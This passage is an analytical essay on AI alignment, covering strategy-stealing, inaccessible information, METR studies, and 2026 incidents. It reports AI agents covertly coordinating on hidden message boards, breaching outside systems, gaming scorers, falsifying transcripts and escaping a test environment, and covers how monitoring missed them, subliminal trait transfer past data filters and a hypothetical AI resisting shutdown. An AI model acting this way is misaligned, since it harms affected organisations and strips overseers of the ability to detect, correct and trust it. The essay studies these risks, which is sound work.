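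The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none could be added to the project without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

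Submissions that failed the tests had these secondary problems about as often as submissions that passed. In this small sample, passing the tests was little evidence of the qualities they didn't cover, but there was no sign that the agent sacrificed those qualities to pass. That looks more like neglect than plan P. METR didn't train the agent on these tests, so the comparison can't show what such training would have done.

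The sample was small, both projects had unusually high standards, and METR's staff reviewed the work instead of the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a later and larger study, addressed some of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests to score solutions. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

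The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of them, so even experts were inconsistent about what was good enough. METR adjusted for this by counting 68% approval as a perfect score. After the adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the models' solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

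METR also showed the maintainers some solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. So the tests were much more likely to accept unsatisfactory work than to reject good work, as one would expect when a test covers only some of the things that matter.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The models' scores with maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

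The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may also do better. Developers could reward code quality more directly by training a model to judge it. METR noted in 2025 that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if such judges work well.

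Even a very good judge of this kind would mainly help with things human reviewers can recognise. Both studies compared a low-effort check with a more careful one, and maintainers can tell good code from bad in a reasonable time, if not always consistently. Nobody has a similar panel of reviewers for the value of an ally's private opinion or the effect of a training change on later AI systems, so we don't know how large the gap is in those rows of the table.

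## Whether hidden AI influence would be noticed

People can't respond to influence they haven't noticed, so it matters a lot how long an AI's activity can go unseen. Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised, give some evidence. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running code or visiting websites. A dash in the table marks a missing date.

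| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When those affected heard from the developer | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | — | — | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | — | — | September |
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board inside OpenAI | From May 12 | Late May (one team only) | Does not apply | August |
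| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI's agents post messages on a German wiki | Over several weeks, earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the public | — | September 4 |
| An OpenAI agent gets out of its test environment | September 20 | Within minutes | — | Late September |

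### Not seeing and not telling

The Medicare case has the most complete record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government statistics portal early on June 19, Australian time, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching back through billions of training and test runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

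At most 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Only the days before OpenAI knew are evidence of how hard the activity was to see. Even during that period, OpenAI's records contained what its staff needed to find the breach, but nobody had looked. The Australian government's own systems also missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

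The dates for Anthropic and Google don't allow this kind of breakdown. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed three breaches that occurred during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, dates the Google case to May. In both cases, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and public disclosure, but the companies may have known about the breaches for much of that time.

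OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of communication between agents that had started two months earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was training and testing experimental models, and that many of the agents were supposed to work alone. On May 12, one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. The agents later built a message board inside a service they shared.

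An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, the people in charge of the response didn't know about the board the agents used to communicate. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts led it to investigate on July 19, and that it connected the incident to Hugging Face the next day. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, gives a different account. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,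 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI already had tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, but it wasn't using them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

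The September 20 case is a somewhat better test, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the training run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. If that is right, developers can notice some unauthorised activity very quickly when they are watching for it. The longer delays in the table would then be due at least as much to where companies chose to look as to any skill the agents had at hiding.

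### What the agents gained

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed account of what the agents did while nobody was watching. Two of them work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

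They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the second board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Over 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

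This was a lot of coordination for a developer to miss, and some of it looked like a search for flexible influence. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. These can serve many different goals, as can the money and computing hardware in Christiano's argument.

There is much less evidence of a long-term plan. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents were wrong about how it worked, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the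 investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by July 19, when OpenAI began stopping the tests. The incident is good evidence that agents can gather resources unobserved for a few days, but not that they can keep them or would use them to pursue a goal of their own.

When OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI had therefore been rewarding behaviour it hadn't noticed. If some of what an AI does to gain influence raises its score, training could also reinforce that behaviour unnoticed, even if no one intended it.

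Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and wherever the agents wrote about their reasons, the stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But developers who search old records to find problems need those records to be accurate. The agents mostly left their written reasoning unaltered, which made the investigation much easier.

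### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The agents on the message board used words that people could read. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that one model can affect another through data in which people can find no message.

The researchers gave a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This "teacher" then produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers threw out any output that contained anything else. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a model without the trait showed no such change.

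The method also worked for a more harmful trait. The researchers trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which was known to make models behave badly in other ways. They again filtered its number sequences, also removing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none. Neither manual inspection nor AI classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data.

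The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the same starting set of internal weights. A short calculation shows why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first training step changes its weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

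*d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²*

which is never negative. So, whatever the examples are about, a small step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's change in weights, and usually moves it closer. If the student has different starting weights, *d* needn't correspond to the same trait in its weights, and the argument fails.

Developers can therefore block this channel by using a different base model for the student, though they often have good reasons to train a model on data from a closely related one. Filtering the data is not enough to block it. The researchers chose the traits and arranged the training, so the experiment doesn't show a model using the channel on purpose. But it shows how a misaligned AI that produces training data could influence later systems even if people read every line of that data.

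The trait is hidden in the data but can be seen in the student's behaviour, so anyone who asks about its favourite animal can discover its preference for owls. However, people have to think of the question, and a trait that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to find.

### Opinions that people think are their own

Influence over people is harder to trace than influence over models. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

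*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a larger study, gives a better idea of where this ability comes from. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly 40% of the original effect remained. A month is long enough to matter for a vote or a purchase, but this result is weak evidence about influence over decades.

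Researchers can measure an AI's influence on people's opinions because they decide who talks to the AI and can compare those people with a control group. This is much harder outside an experiment. Suppose 100,000 people use an AI adviser, and 5% of them would have changed their minds about some issue anyway. If the adviser raises this to 8%, 8,000 people change their minds, 3,000 of them because of the AI. Nobody can tell which 3,000, since all 8,000 can give reasons for their new opinion. If nearly everyone uses the same adviser, there may be no comparison group to show that the figure would have been 5% without it.

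The Hugging Face investigators could read what agents wrote to themselves before and after discovering the message board. They found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack had quickly joined in. Influence on people would be harder to detect because they don't leave a similar record of their thoughts.

An AI can also affect decisions without arguing for anything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI shapes the options that people see. A manager who chooses between three suppliers may never learn that an AI left out a fourth. Boudreaux calls this "practically invisible" and suggests watching trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendations. I think a fall in overrides would be a useful but ambiguous warning sign, because people will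 also stop overriding recommendations that are consistently good. His work with the mathematician Alvin Moon models how AI could erode human control over group decisions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### The cases nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that someone found and someone made public. Outsiders made the German wiki incident public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone watching the site would have noticed, but it was almost abandoned. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more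 sites than known* (2026) reports that within days, outside investigators had identified more than ten other sites that agents had used for unauthorised messages.

Finding AI activity doesn't always reveal who was behind it. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found agents using US federal and state government websites in unintended ways, but couldn't clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. If people can't tell which AI is gaining influence, they will struggle to work out how much any one AI has.

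Developers also know about incidents that the public doesn't. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents when the state sued. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the numbers are right, OpenAI had not publicly reported about two thirds of the cases it knew about.

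This makes it risky to compare companies by their published incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Anthropic may simply have described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. Similarly, five of the seven rows in the table above are about OpenAI, which journalists and investigators have studied especially closely since July.

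Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases everyone has missed. Suppose a developer finds 60 incidents and outside researchers find 20, of which 15 are also on the developer's list. The developer has found three quarters of the outsiders' cases. If it has found three quarters of all cases, there are 80 in total, and 15 of them are on neither list. But this assumes that the developer is as likely to find the cases outsiders missed as the ones they found. Well-hidden cases are probably hard for both groups to find, so the true number is likely to be higher. The method also misses influence that breaks no rule, such as persuasion, because neither group would list it as an incident.

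The delays in the table are probably too short for a similar reason. Imagine that ten incidents happen every month from January, and that people discover half of them after one month and the other half after a year. By the end of June there have been 60 incidents, and people know about 25 of them. All 25 took a month to discover, so a month looks like the normal delay, although the true average is six and a half months. In the same way, a table of 2026 incidents compiled in December 2026 can't include any that take more than a year to discover.

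## Whether an aligned AI could find and recognise a matching plan

Christiano assumes that an aligned AI can find plans as good as a misaligned AI's by itself, and that its users will be able to tell that those plans are worth carrying out. His argument therefore doesn't depend on people copying the misaligned AI, which they can't rely on doing because its activity can go unseen for months.

### Cryptic strategies

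In 2019, Christiano called the secret plans that worried Wei Dai "cryptic strategies". He thought an aligned AI could match them by discovering and acting on the same facts about how to gain influence that a misaligned AI would discover, or by discovering other facts that were just as useful.

Dai asked what would happen if the user didn't realise the value of some resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes a long time to develop. An AI that relies on its user to decide which resources are worth having will probably lose to one that makes long-term plans better than any human can.

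Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to know which resources are valuable. If the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful than the ones their own AI is gathering, then the AI would do better by the user's own standards if it copied those agents, and an AI that understands this argument should do so.

Dai answered with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman AI may see that the opponent is getting better positions, but this doesn't tell them what to play. All they can do is hand every move to an AI of their own that plays directly to win.

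Letting a program choose your moves is fairly safe in chess, because anyone can check its record over thousands of games and everyone agrees on who won each one. People can't play out the long-run future thousands of times to see which adviser does best. Dai's example therefore shows that knowing you are behind isn't enough to catch up, and that you may have to trust an adviser whose advice you can't check.

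#### What the user wants

Dai thought that, in general, an AI that respects its users' short-term preferences will also respect their mistakes, which may include failing to understand a subtle strategy. Christiano said that by short-term preferences he meant something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits" than "start a car company".

Dai thought Christiano was using the term in two senses. In earlier posts, Christiano had described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Narrow tasks make it easier to argue that an AI is safe, and a broad instruction makes it easier to argue that an AI is competitive, but an argument for strategy-stealing needs one AI that is both safe and competitive.

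Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only steps in training. The AI that people ended up using would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would reflect everything misaligned AIs know. He also said he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, not the ones they state now. People may be unable to tell whether they are in control of a situation, so an AI meant to keep them in control can't simply go by their current opinion.

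This helped Dai distinguish understanding a plan from evaluating it. If an AI carries out only plans that people can understand, it can't use a superhuman strategy. But people might be able to evaluate a plan they don't understand, for instance by having other AIs examine the reasons for it. Dai guessed that Christiano had in mind an AI that could carry out plans people can evaluate but not understand, since only that kind of AI could match a misaligned AI's plans.

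Dai pointed out that an AI acting on its users' reflective preferences might resist being shut down because it had decided, rightly or wrongly, that they would want it to keep running if they thought about it more. Christiano agreed that people might want to make every AI accept correction, even where they wouldn't prefer this on reflection. That would be a sensible precaution against an AI that has misjudged them, but it would also prevent an aligned AI from using some plans that a misaligned one could use.

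In 2020, after Christiano had written about inaccessible information, Dai asked whether these reflective preferences might be inaccessible too. Christiano said yes, because they depend on how good a situation really is, and people may have no way to check that. He added that he hadn't become more pessimistic and was trying to pin down the hard cases. Still, this leaves a large gap in his 2019 answer, which described an AI that would match a misaligned AI's plans but not how anyone could train one.

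### From plan A to plan A*

The 2020 version of the argument makes the hole easier to see. It goes as follows:

1. Let A be any plan that an AI could use to bring about some outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips.
2. Suppose that for every such A there is a matching plan, A*, which would help people get what they want in the long term without putting them at a competitive disadvantage in the short term.
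3. If most people had AIs that carried out plans like A*, misaligned AIs carrying out plans like A couldn't outcompete them.
4. But people can only choose A* if they can work out that it serves them.
5. "A leads to paperclips" may be accessible when "A* leads to human flourishing" is not.
6. In that case, someone can build an AI that picks A because of where it leads, but nobody can build one that picks A* for the same reason.

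Christiano's original statement of the assumption covers only the second step. The assumption could be true and still not help, just as the first player in Hex has a winning strategy but may not know what it is.

The fourth step is easy if A only makes money, because people can compare bank accounts. It is harder if A depends on, say, winning a government's trust or training the next generation of AI systems. Sending the benefits to people instead of the misaligned AI may then change much of the plan. People would have to judge whether the changed plan still works and whether it would really leave them in control.

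#### What poor recognition costs

Poor recognition can waste most of a very good search. Suppose an aligned AI and a misaligned AI each come up with 1,000 plans, and the true worth of the plans follows a bell curve. The misaligned AI can tell which plan is best for its own goal. People choose whichever of their AI's plans they rate highest, but their ratings are only partly related to what the plans are worth. On average,

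*worth of the plan people choose = r × worth of the best plan*

where worth is measured from the average plan and r is the correlation between people's ratings and true worth. The best of 1,000 plans is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.5, people get a plan that is only 1.6 standard deviations above average. They could have done as well with about 12 plans and perfect judgement.

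A bigger search doesn't help much. If each side searches a million plans, the misaligned AI picks one 4.9 standard deviations above the average plan, and people pick one 2.4 above. With perfect judgement, people could have done as well by searching about 80 plans.

This example assumes that people's mistakes are random. If some plans look good because their harms are hidden, like the sales plan that destroyed a company's goodwill, people will tend to pick those plans and do even worse. On the other hand, the aligned AI could raise r by explaining the plans well. But its explanations help only if they make good plans more convincing than bad ones.

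Christiano saw two ways to deal with the problem. People could make sure nobody acts on information like "A leads to lots of paperclips", or they could find a way to access the information that A* is good for them.

### Why the odds favour misaligned goals

To choose good plans, people need one particular thing to be accessible, namely how well a plan serves them. But Christiano writes that "danger just requires anything to be accessible", by which he means any long-term goal that an AI could pursue better by gaining influence, even one that nobody wanted.

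Suppose there are 20 such goals and each has a 10% chance of being accessible, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is accessible is then 88%, but the chance for any particular goal that people might care about is still only 10%. The difference would be smaller if goals tend to become accessible together. For example, if models turn out to be good at predicting the distant future in general, many goals could become accessible at once, including some good ones.

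Christiano gave several reasons to expect some long-term goal to be accessible. A model that has learned to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might also be able to predict it over the next 50 years. If not, it might extend its predictions to some other quantity that happens to fit the way it represents the world. More generally, a model has to do something in situations very unlike its training. Christiano thought the best reason to expect it not to make clever long-term plans was that it might be unable to, and that reason weakens as models improve.

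Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, added another reason in a review of the post. If part of an AI system has goals of its own, that part can use whatever the system knows, including things its developers can't access. So a misaligned AI can act on its knowledge that a plan leads to paperclips without anyone having to verify it.

A misaligned AI may still face a smaller version of the same problem. If it relies on other AI systems or trains a successor, it has to make sure that they share its goal, and it may not be able to check this either. This is less of a problem for an AI that can run more copies of itself.

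### Three conditions for a safety problem

Christiano thought inaccessible information becomes a safety problem when people care about inaccessible facts, those facts give a competitive advantage to whoever can use them, and some AIs can use them to gain influence.

#### People care about inaccessible facts

If people cared only about things they could check, they could ask an AI for those things directly. For example, if life expectancy were accessible, someone who wanted only to live as long as possible could ask which actions would achieve that and then carry them out.

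But most people want the world to be good, not just to look good on camera. They care what happens inside other people's heads, and perhaps inside computers. They may also care about things far away in space or time. They also want to reach the right moral conclusions, not just believe they have, and that could take a lot of thought. Christiano was therefore sceptical that anyone could pick a single accessible quantity that captures everything people care about.

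One commenter suggested that questions like "What is Alice thinking?" may have no single correct answer if there is really no way to tell, in which case people would be better off with an AI that says something useful than with one that looks for a hidden truth. This is reasonable for some questions, perhaps including some moral ones. But it doesn't apply to questions like whether a supplier will cut off a company in a crisis, which do have an answer that people will learn too late.

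The first condition is very plausible, but it matters less for strategy-stealing than it might seem. People need only flexible influence, so the argument depends mainly on whether they can judge influence itself.

#### Inaccessible facts are a competitive advantage

People could ask their AI which plan would put them in a good position next year, so that they don't have to judge the next few centuries. The plan might involve gathering resources and keeping everyone safe. This is a natural fallback for people who want flexible influence.

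Whether a position is good may be inaccessible too. Christiano wrote that people would have to know, among other things, which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether anyone is manipulating them or their surroundings. Even in business, where society tries hard to keep records that outsiders can check, people have to value intellectual property and guess which relationships will matter. He thought such facts would matter even more in areas like biology, cybersecurity and finance, and that people who relied on measurable stand-ins might lose in the same way as the company in his example that is run entirely by A/B tests.

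An AI's reasons for its judgements may also be hard to put into words. Christiano compared such judgements to a person's sense that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. The person may have no argument beyond having been right before. A scientific theory can also rest mostly on its record of predictions, but theories are usually simple enough for people to examine, unlike a large collection of intuitions.

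Waiting a year to see how a plan turns out would only partly help people judge it. It would reveal some mistakes, such as trusting an unreliable ally. People could count their money and computers at the end of the year, but whether those resources put them in a good position depends on what they can do with them in the following years, so they would have to make the same kind of judgement again. Each lesson would also take a year, while a misaligned AI that already has good judgement could act on it straight away.

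There is some evidence for this second condition. METR found that about half of the AI-written solutions that passed their tests weren't good enough to merge, so an easy check can miss a lot. But this doesn't show how large an advantage a competitor would gain by attending to what the check missed, or whether it would be enough to win. Companies that manage their reputation and staff badly often survive for years. If people can check most of what matters, they might lose only a little.

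#### Some AIs can plan with inaccessible facts

If no AI could use inaccessible facts to pursue long-term goals, people would miss some opportunities, but nobody would exploit their ignorance of those facts. Everyone would have to rely on the same measurable proxies, so the 99% could keep their share.

The 1%/99% case assumes that a misaligned AI exists, but not that it is good at this kind of planning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered resources without being observed, but that is little evidence that AIs can judge which resources will matter in ten years.

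This makes the third condition the least certain today. It also seems the most likely to change, because improvements that would make an aligned AI a good adviser would also make a misaligned AI a good planner. Christiano thought that once all three conditions hold there is "a real problem", and that the remaining question is how big it is.

### An AI that serves some goals better than others

People might not have to recognise each matching plan if they could check the AI that produces it. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worried that an AI might need strategies that are hard to justify to the people or systems overseeing it. If the AI could show that its way of planning was "value-neutral", meaning that it doesn't help some goals more than others, the overseers could let it use those strategies without judging each one.

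Imagine that groups with different goals each hold some share of all resources, and each gets a copy of the same AI. If the AI is value-neutral, their shares should stay about the same. Hubinger's first attempt at a measure was

*non-neutrality = standard deviation, over all goals, of (value achieved with the AI − value achieved by doing nothing)*

If the AI helps every goal equally, the standard deviation is zero. Hubinger adapted this measure from one by Alex Turner and colleagues, which takes the average size of the changes an action makes to an agent's ability to achieve various goals. Hubinger instead measures how much those changes differ from one another.

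This gives strategy-stealing a second meaning. Christiano had asked whether people could match the other agents in the world, while Hubinger asked whether a single AI would serve every goal equally well if many people used copies of it for different purposes. He thought the two meanings would roughly coincide if most early advanced AIs were similar, since developers would usually rather copy an existing system than design a new one.

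#### Measuring the difference in bits

One weakness of the first measure is that it can make an AI look very biased just because some goals are impossible. An AI that tried equally hard to make paperclips and perpetual motion machines would easily make paperclips but no perpetual motion machines.

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (Hubinger, 2020), he measured instead how unusual the AI's results are among everything it could have done. Suppose you rank all possible policies by how well they serve some goal, then pick one at random from the best fraction q. If the AI does as well as this on average, its optimisation power for that goal is

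*−log₂ q*

An AI that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 policies has 10 bits of optimisation power, and one that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in about a million has 20. (This fraction, q, should be the largest that does at least as well as the AI. Hubinger defines it as the smallest, but a smaller fraction always does better.) The ranking gives more weight to simple policies, so goals that require complicated policies take more bits.

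A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces AIs with about the same number of bits for every goal people might want to give them. Suppose one AI has 20 bits for making money, 10 for keeping a family safe and 6 for leaving the world in a good state, while another has 12 bits for each. Both average 12 bits, but the standard deviation is about 6 bits for the first and zero for the second, so only a training method that produces AIs like the second is compatible.

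Hubinger illustrated the danger with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Suppose an AI sincerely tries to do whatever Pichai asks, but is much better at making money for Google than at improving the world. Pichai might give it a lot of influence to make money, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might foresee this and do it anyway, because Google has to compete with companies using similar AIs.

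This example has no misaligned AI, so it doesn't need Christiano's third condition. People keep all the influence, but the easily measured part of their values gains at the expense of the rest. In the 1%/99% case, people could have this problem as well as competition from a misaligned AI.

#### Whether anyone could check it

Hubinger's definition requires a list of the goals people might care about, and nobody has a complete one. More seriously, people can't find out how many bits an AI has for "leaving the world in a good state" without knowing how well it does at that, and if they could measure this, they could reward it directly. So testing the AI's results won't show whether it is neutral between goals people can measure and goals they can't.

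Hubinger wanted to get around this by inspecting the AI's internal workings. A commenter pointed out that a deceptive AI might produce whatever made it look neutral. Hubinger answered that he would examine the AI's algorithm rather than its output, but agreed that such a trick would still be possible if the AI cared about what happened later. Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who had summarised the strategy-stealing post, doubted that an AI's way of pursuing goals can be cleanly separated from the goals themselves. If the two can't be separated, there may be no neutral part to inspect.

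Shah also asked why people couldn't tell the AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. This sounds like good advice for Pichai. But if Google follows it and its competitors don't, Google will fall behind, which is the situation Hubinger worried about.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs that care mainly about scoring well on their current task would probably be of little use early on for important safety and strategy problems, because they would only try to do well in ways that are easy to verify. This form of non-neutrality would directly affect the search for A*, since finding it is a strategy problem.

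*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. The post judges this to be "somewhat similar to the current situation", but doesn't measure the similarity. It suggests using few resources to satisfy the AI's desire for a high score, so that the AI might concentrate on work that is hard to check. If this worked, developers could get more help with such work without first learning to verify the answers, though they would still have trouble telling whether the approach had worked.

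### Objections to the argument

#### Good reasoning may carry over

Shah thought inaccessible information was an important idea but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning still works well over much longer periods than anyone can check. If it does, AI reasoning will probably also work well on new questions. The danger would then come mainly from AIs applying good reasoning to the wrong goals, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

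Shah is probably right about many questions. People reach correct conclusions in areas where nobody can check their answers, and there's no obvious reason AIs couldn't. But an AI can reason well about a question and still not report its conclusion, as with the model that predicts Alice's words without describing her thoughts.

People also can't reach some judgements just by thinking for longer. An AI trained on millions of transactions may learn which suppliers will become important, and a person who hasn't seen those transactions can't work this out by reflection. Shah's objection therefore works better for moral and strategic arguments than for intuitions built up from experience.

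#### Measuring the ability to achieve goals

Turner thought part of the problem was fairly easy. People can define resources mathematically without knowing their own final goals, by asking how well they could achieve many different goals from their current position and taking the average. He called this measure "average optimal value". Someone in a good position to paint houses blue is probably also in a good position to pursue whatever they really care about.

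Suppose there are three possible goals. A stock of money might let you score 8 out of 10 on each, for an average of 8. A specialised paint factory might let you score 10 on one and 1 on each of the others, for an average of 4. An AI told to raise the average would choose the money, which is the more flexible kind of influence.

Turner admitted that this average is inaccessible, though less so than people's true values. Nobody can observe how well they would have done at goals they never pursued. The average also depends on what any competitors are doing, so a misaligned AI with a secret plan makes it harder to estimate.

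Christiano agreed that access to average optimal value would be progress, but didn't think it would cover everything. People also want to be safe and to think clearly without interference, and an AI that only raises the average might not protect either. It would also work only on the kind of AI safety that helps with the mix of goals used to calculate the average. His main question was how to access the average. Turner's proposal should help by making the target simpler, but people would still have to trust an estimate they can't check.

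#### Safety may always have a price

Kosoy doubted that gaining access to inaccessible information would make aligned AI fully competitive. She thought a trade-off between safety and performance was probably unavoidable, so any method of doing so would either create a new weakness for a misaligned AI to exploit or make the aligned AI less effective.

Kosoy gave the example of an AI that learns to predict what a person would come up with after thinking about a problem. A paperclip-maximising AI can use everything it knows to answer "how do I make more paperclips?". The human-imitating AI can only look for ways to achieve human goals by predicting what a person would suggest, and this extra step loses something even if its predictions are perfect. She would instead try to secure a period in which people have aligned superhuman AIs and nobody deploys dangerous misaligned ones, and use that time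 to set up defences.

Kosoy's example is convincing about that method. Christiano also doubted that methods of this kind would be enough by themselves, because some of a model's knowledge might never appear in human reasoning, however much help the person had. Neither point shows that every method must involve a trade-off, which Kosoy presented as likely, not proven.

If safety precautions destroyed half of people's resources once, their share in the 1%/99% case would fall only from 99% to 98%, since they would still have 49.5 units against 1. Precautions that slowed their growth slightly every year could do much more damage over a long period. Kosoy's objection therefore matters most if aligned AI has to keep taking such precautions and a misaligned AI does not.

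## Getting an AI to report what people cannot check

People could use a matching plan if the AI that found it told them truthfully whether the plan serves them. An AI that can find such a plan probably has most of the relevant knowledge already, but training it to answer questions may not make its answers truthful. Training rewards answers that the trainers approve of, and they may approve of a false answer when they can't check it.

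### Three models and three checks

Christiano set out the problem in 2020 by comparing three models:

- **M** predicts facts people can check, like the model that predicts Alice's words without describing her thoughts.
- **M\*** uses everything in M and adds the machinery needed to put M's knowledge into words. If someone asks whether Alice is happy, it gives its honest best estimate.
- **The instrumental policy** also uses everything in M, but it replaces each question with a different one: which answer will the trainers score highest? The trainers' scores are something people can check, so M can already predict them.

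Suppose Alice is miserable but hides it well. M\* outputs "she is unhappy", while the instrumental policy outputs "she is happy" because it predicts that the trainers will find that more believable. The trainers want M\* and have three checks that might help them get it.

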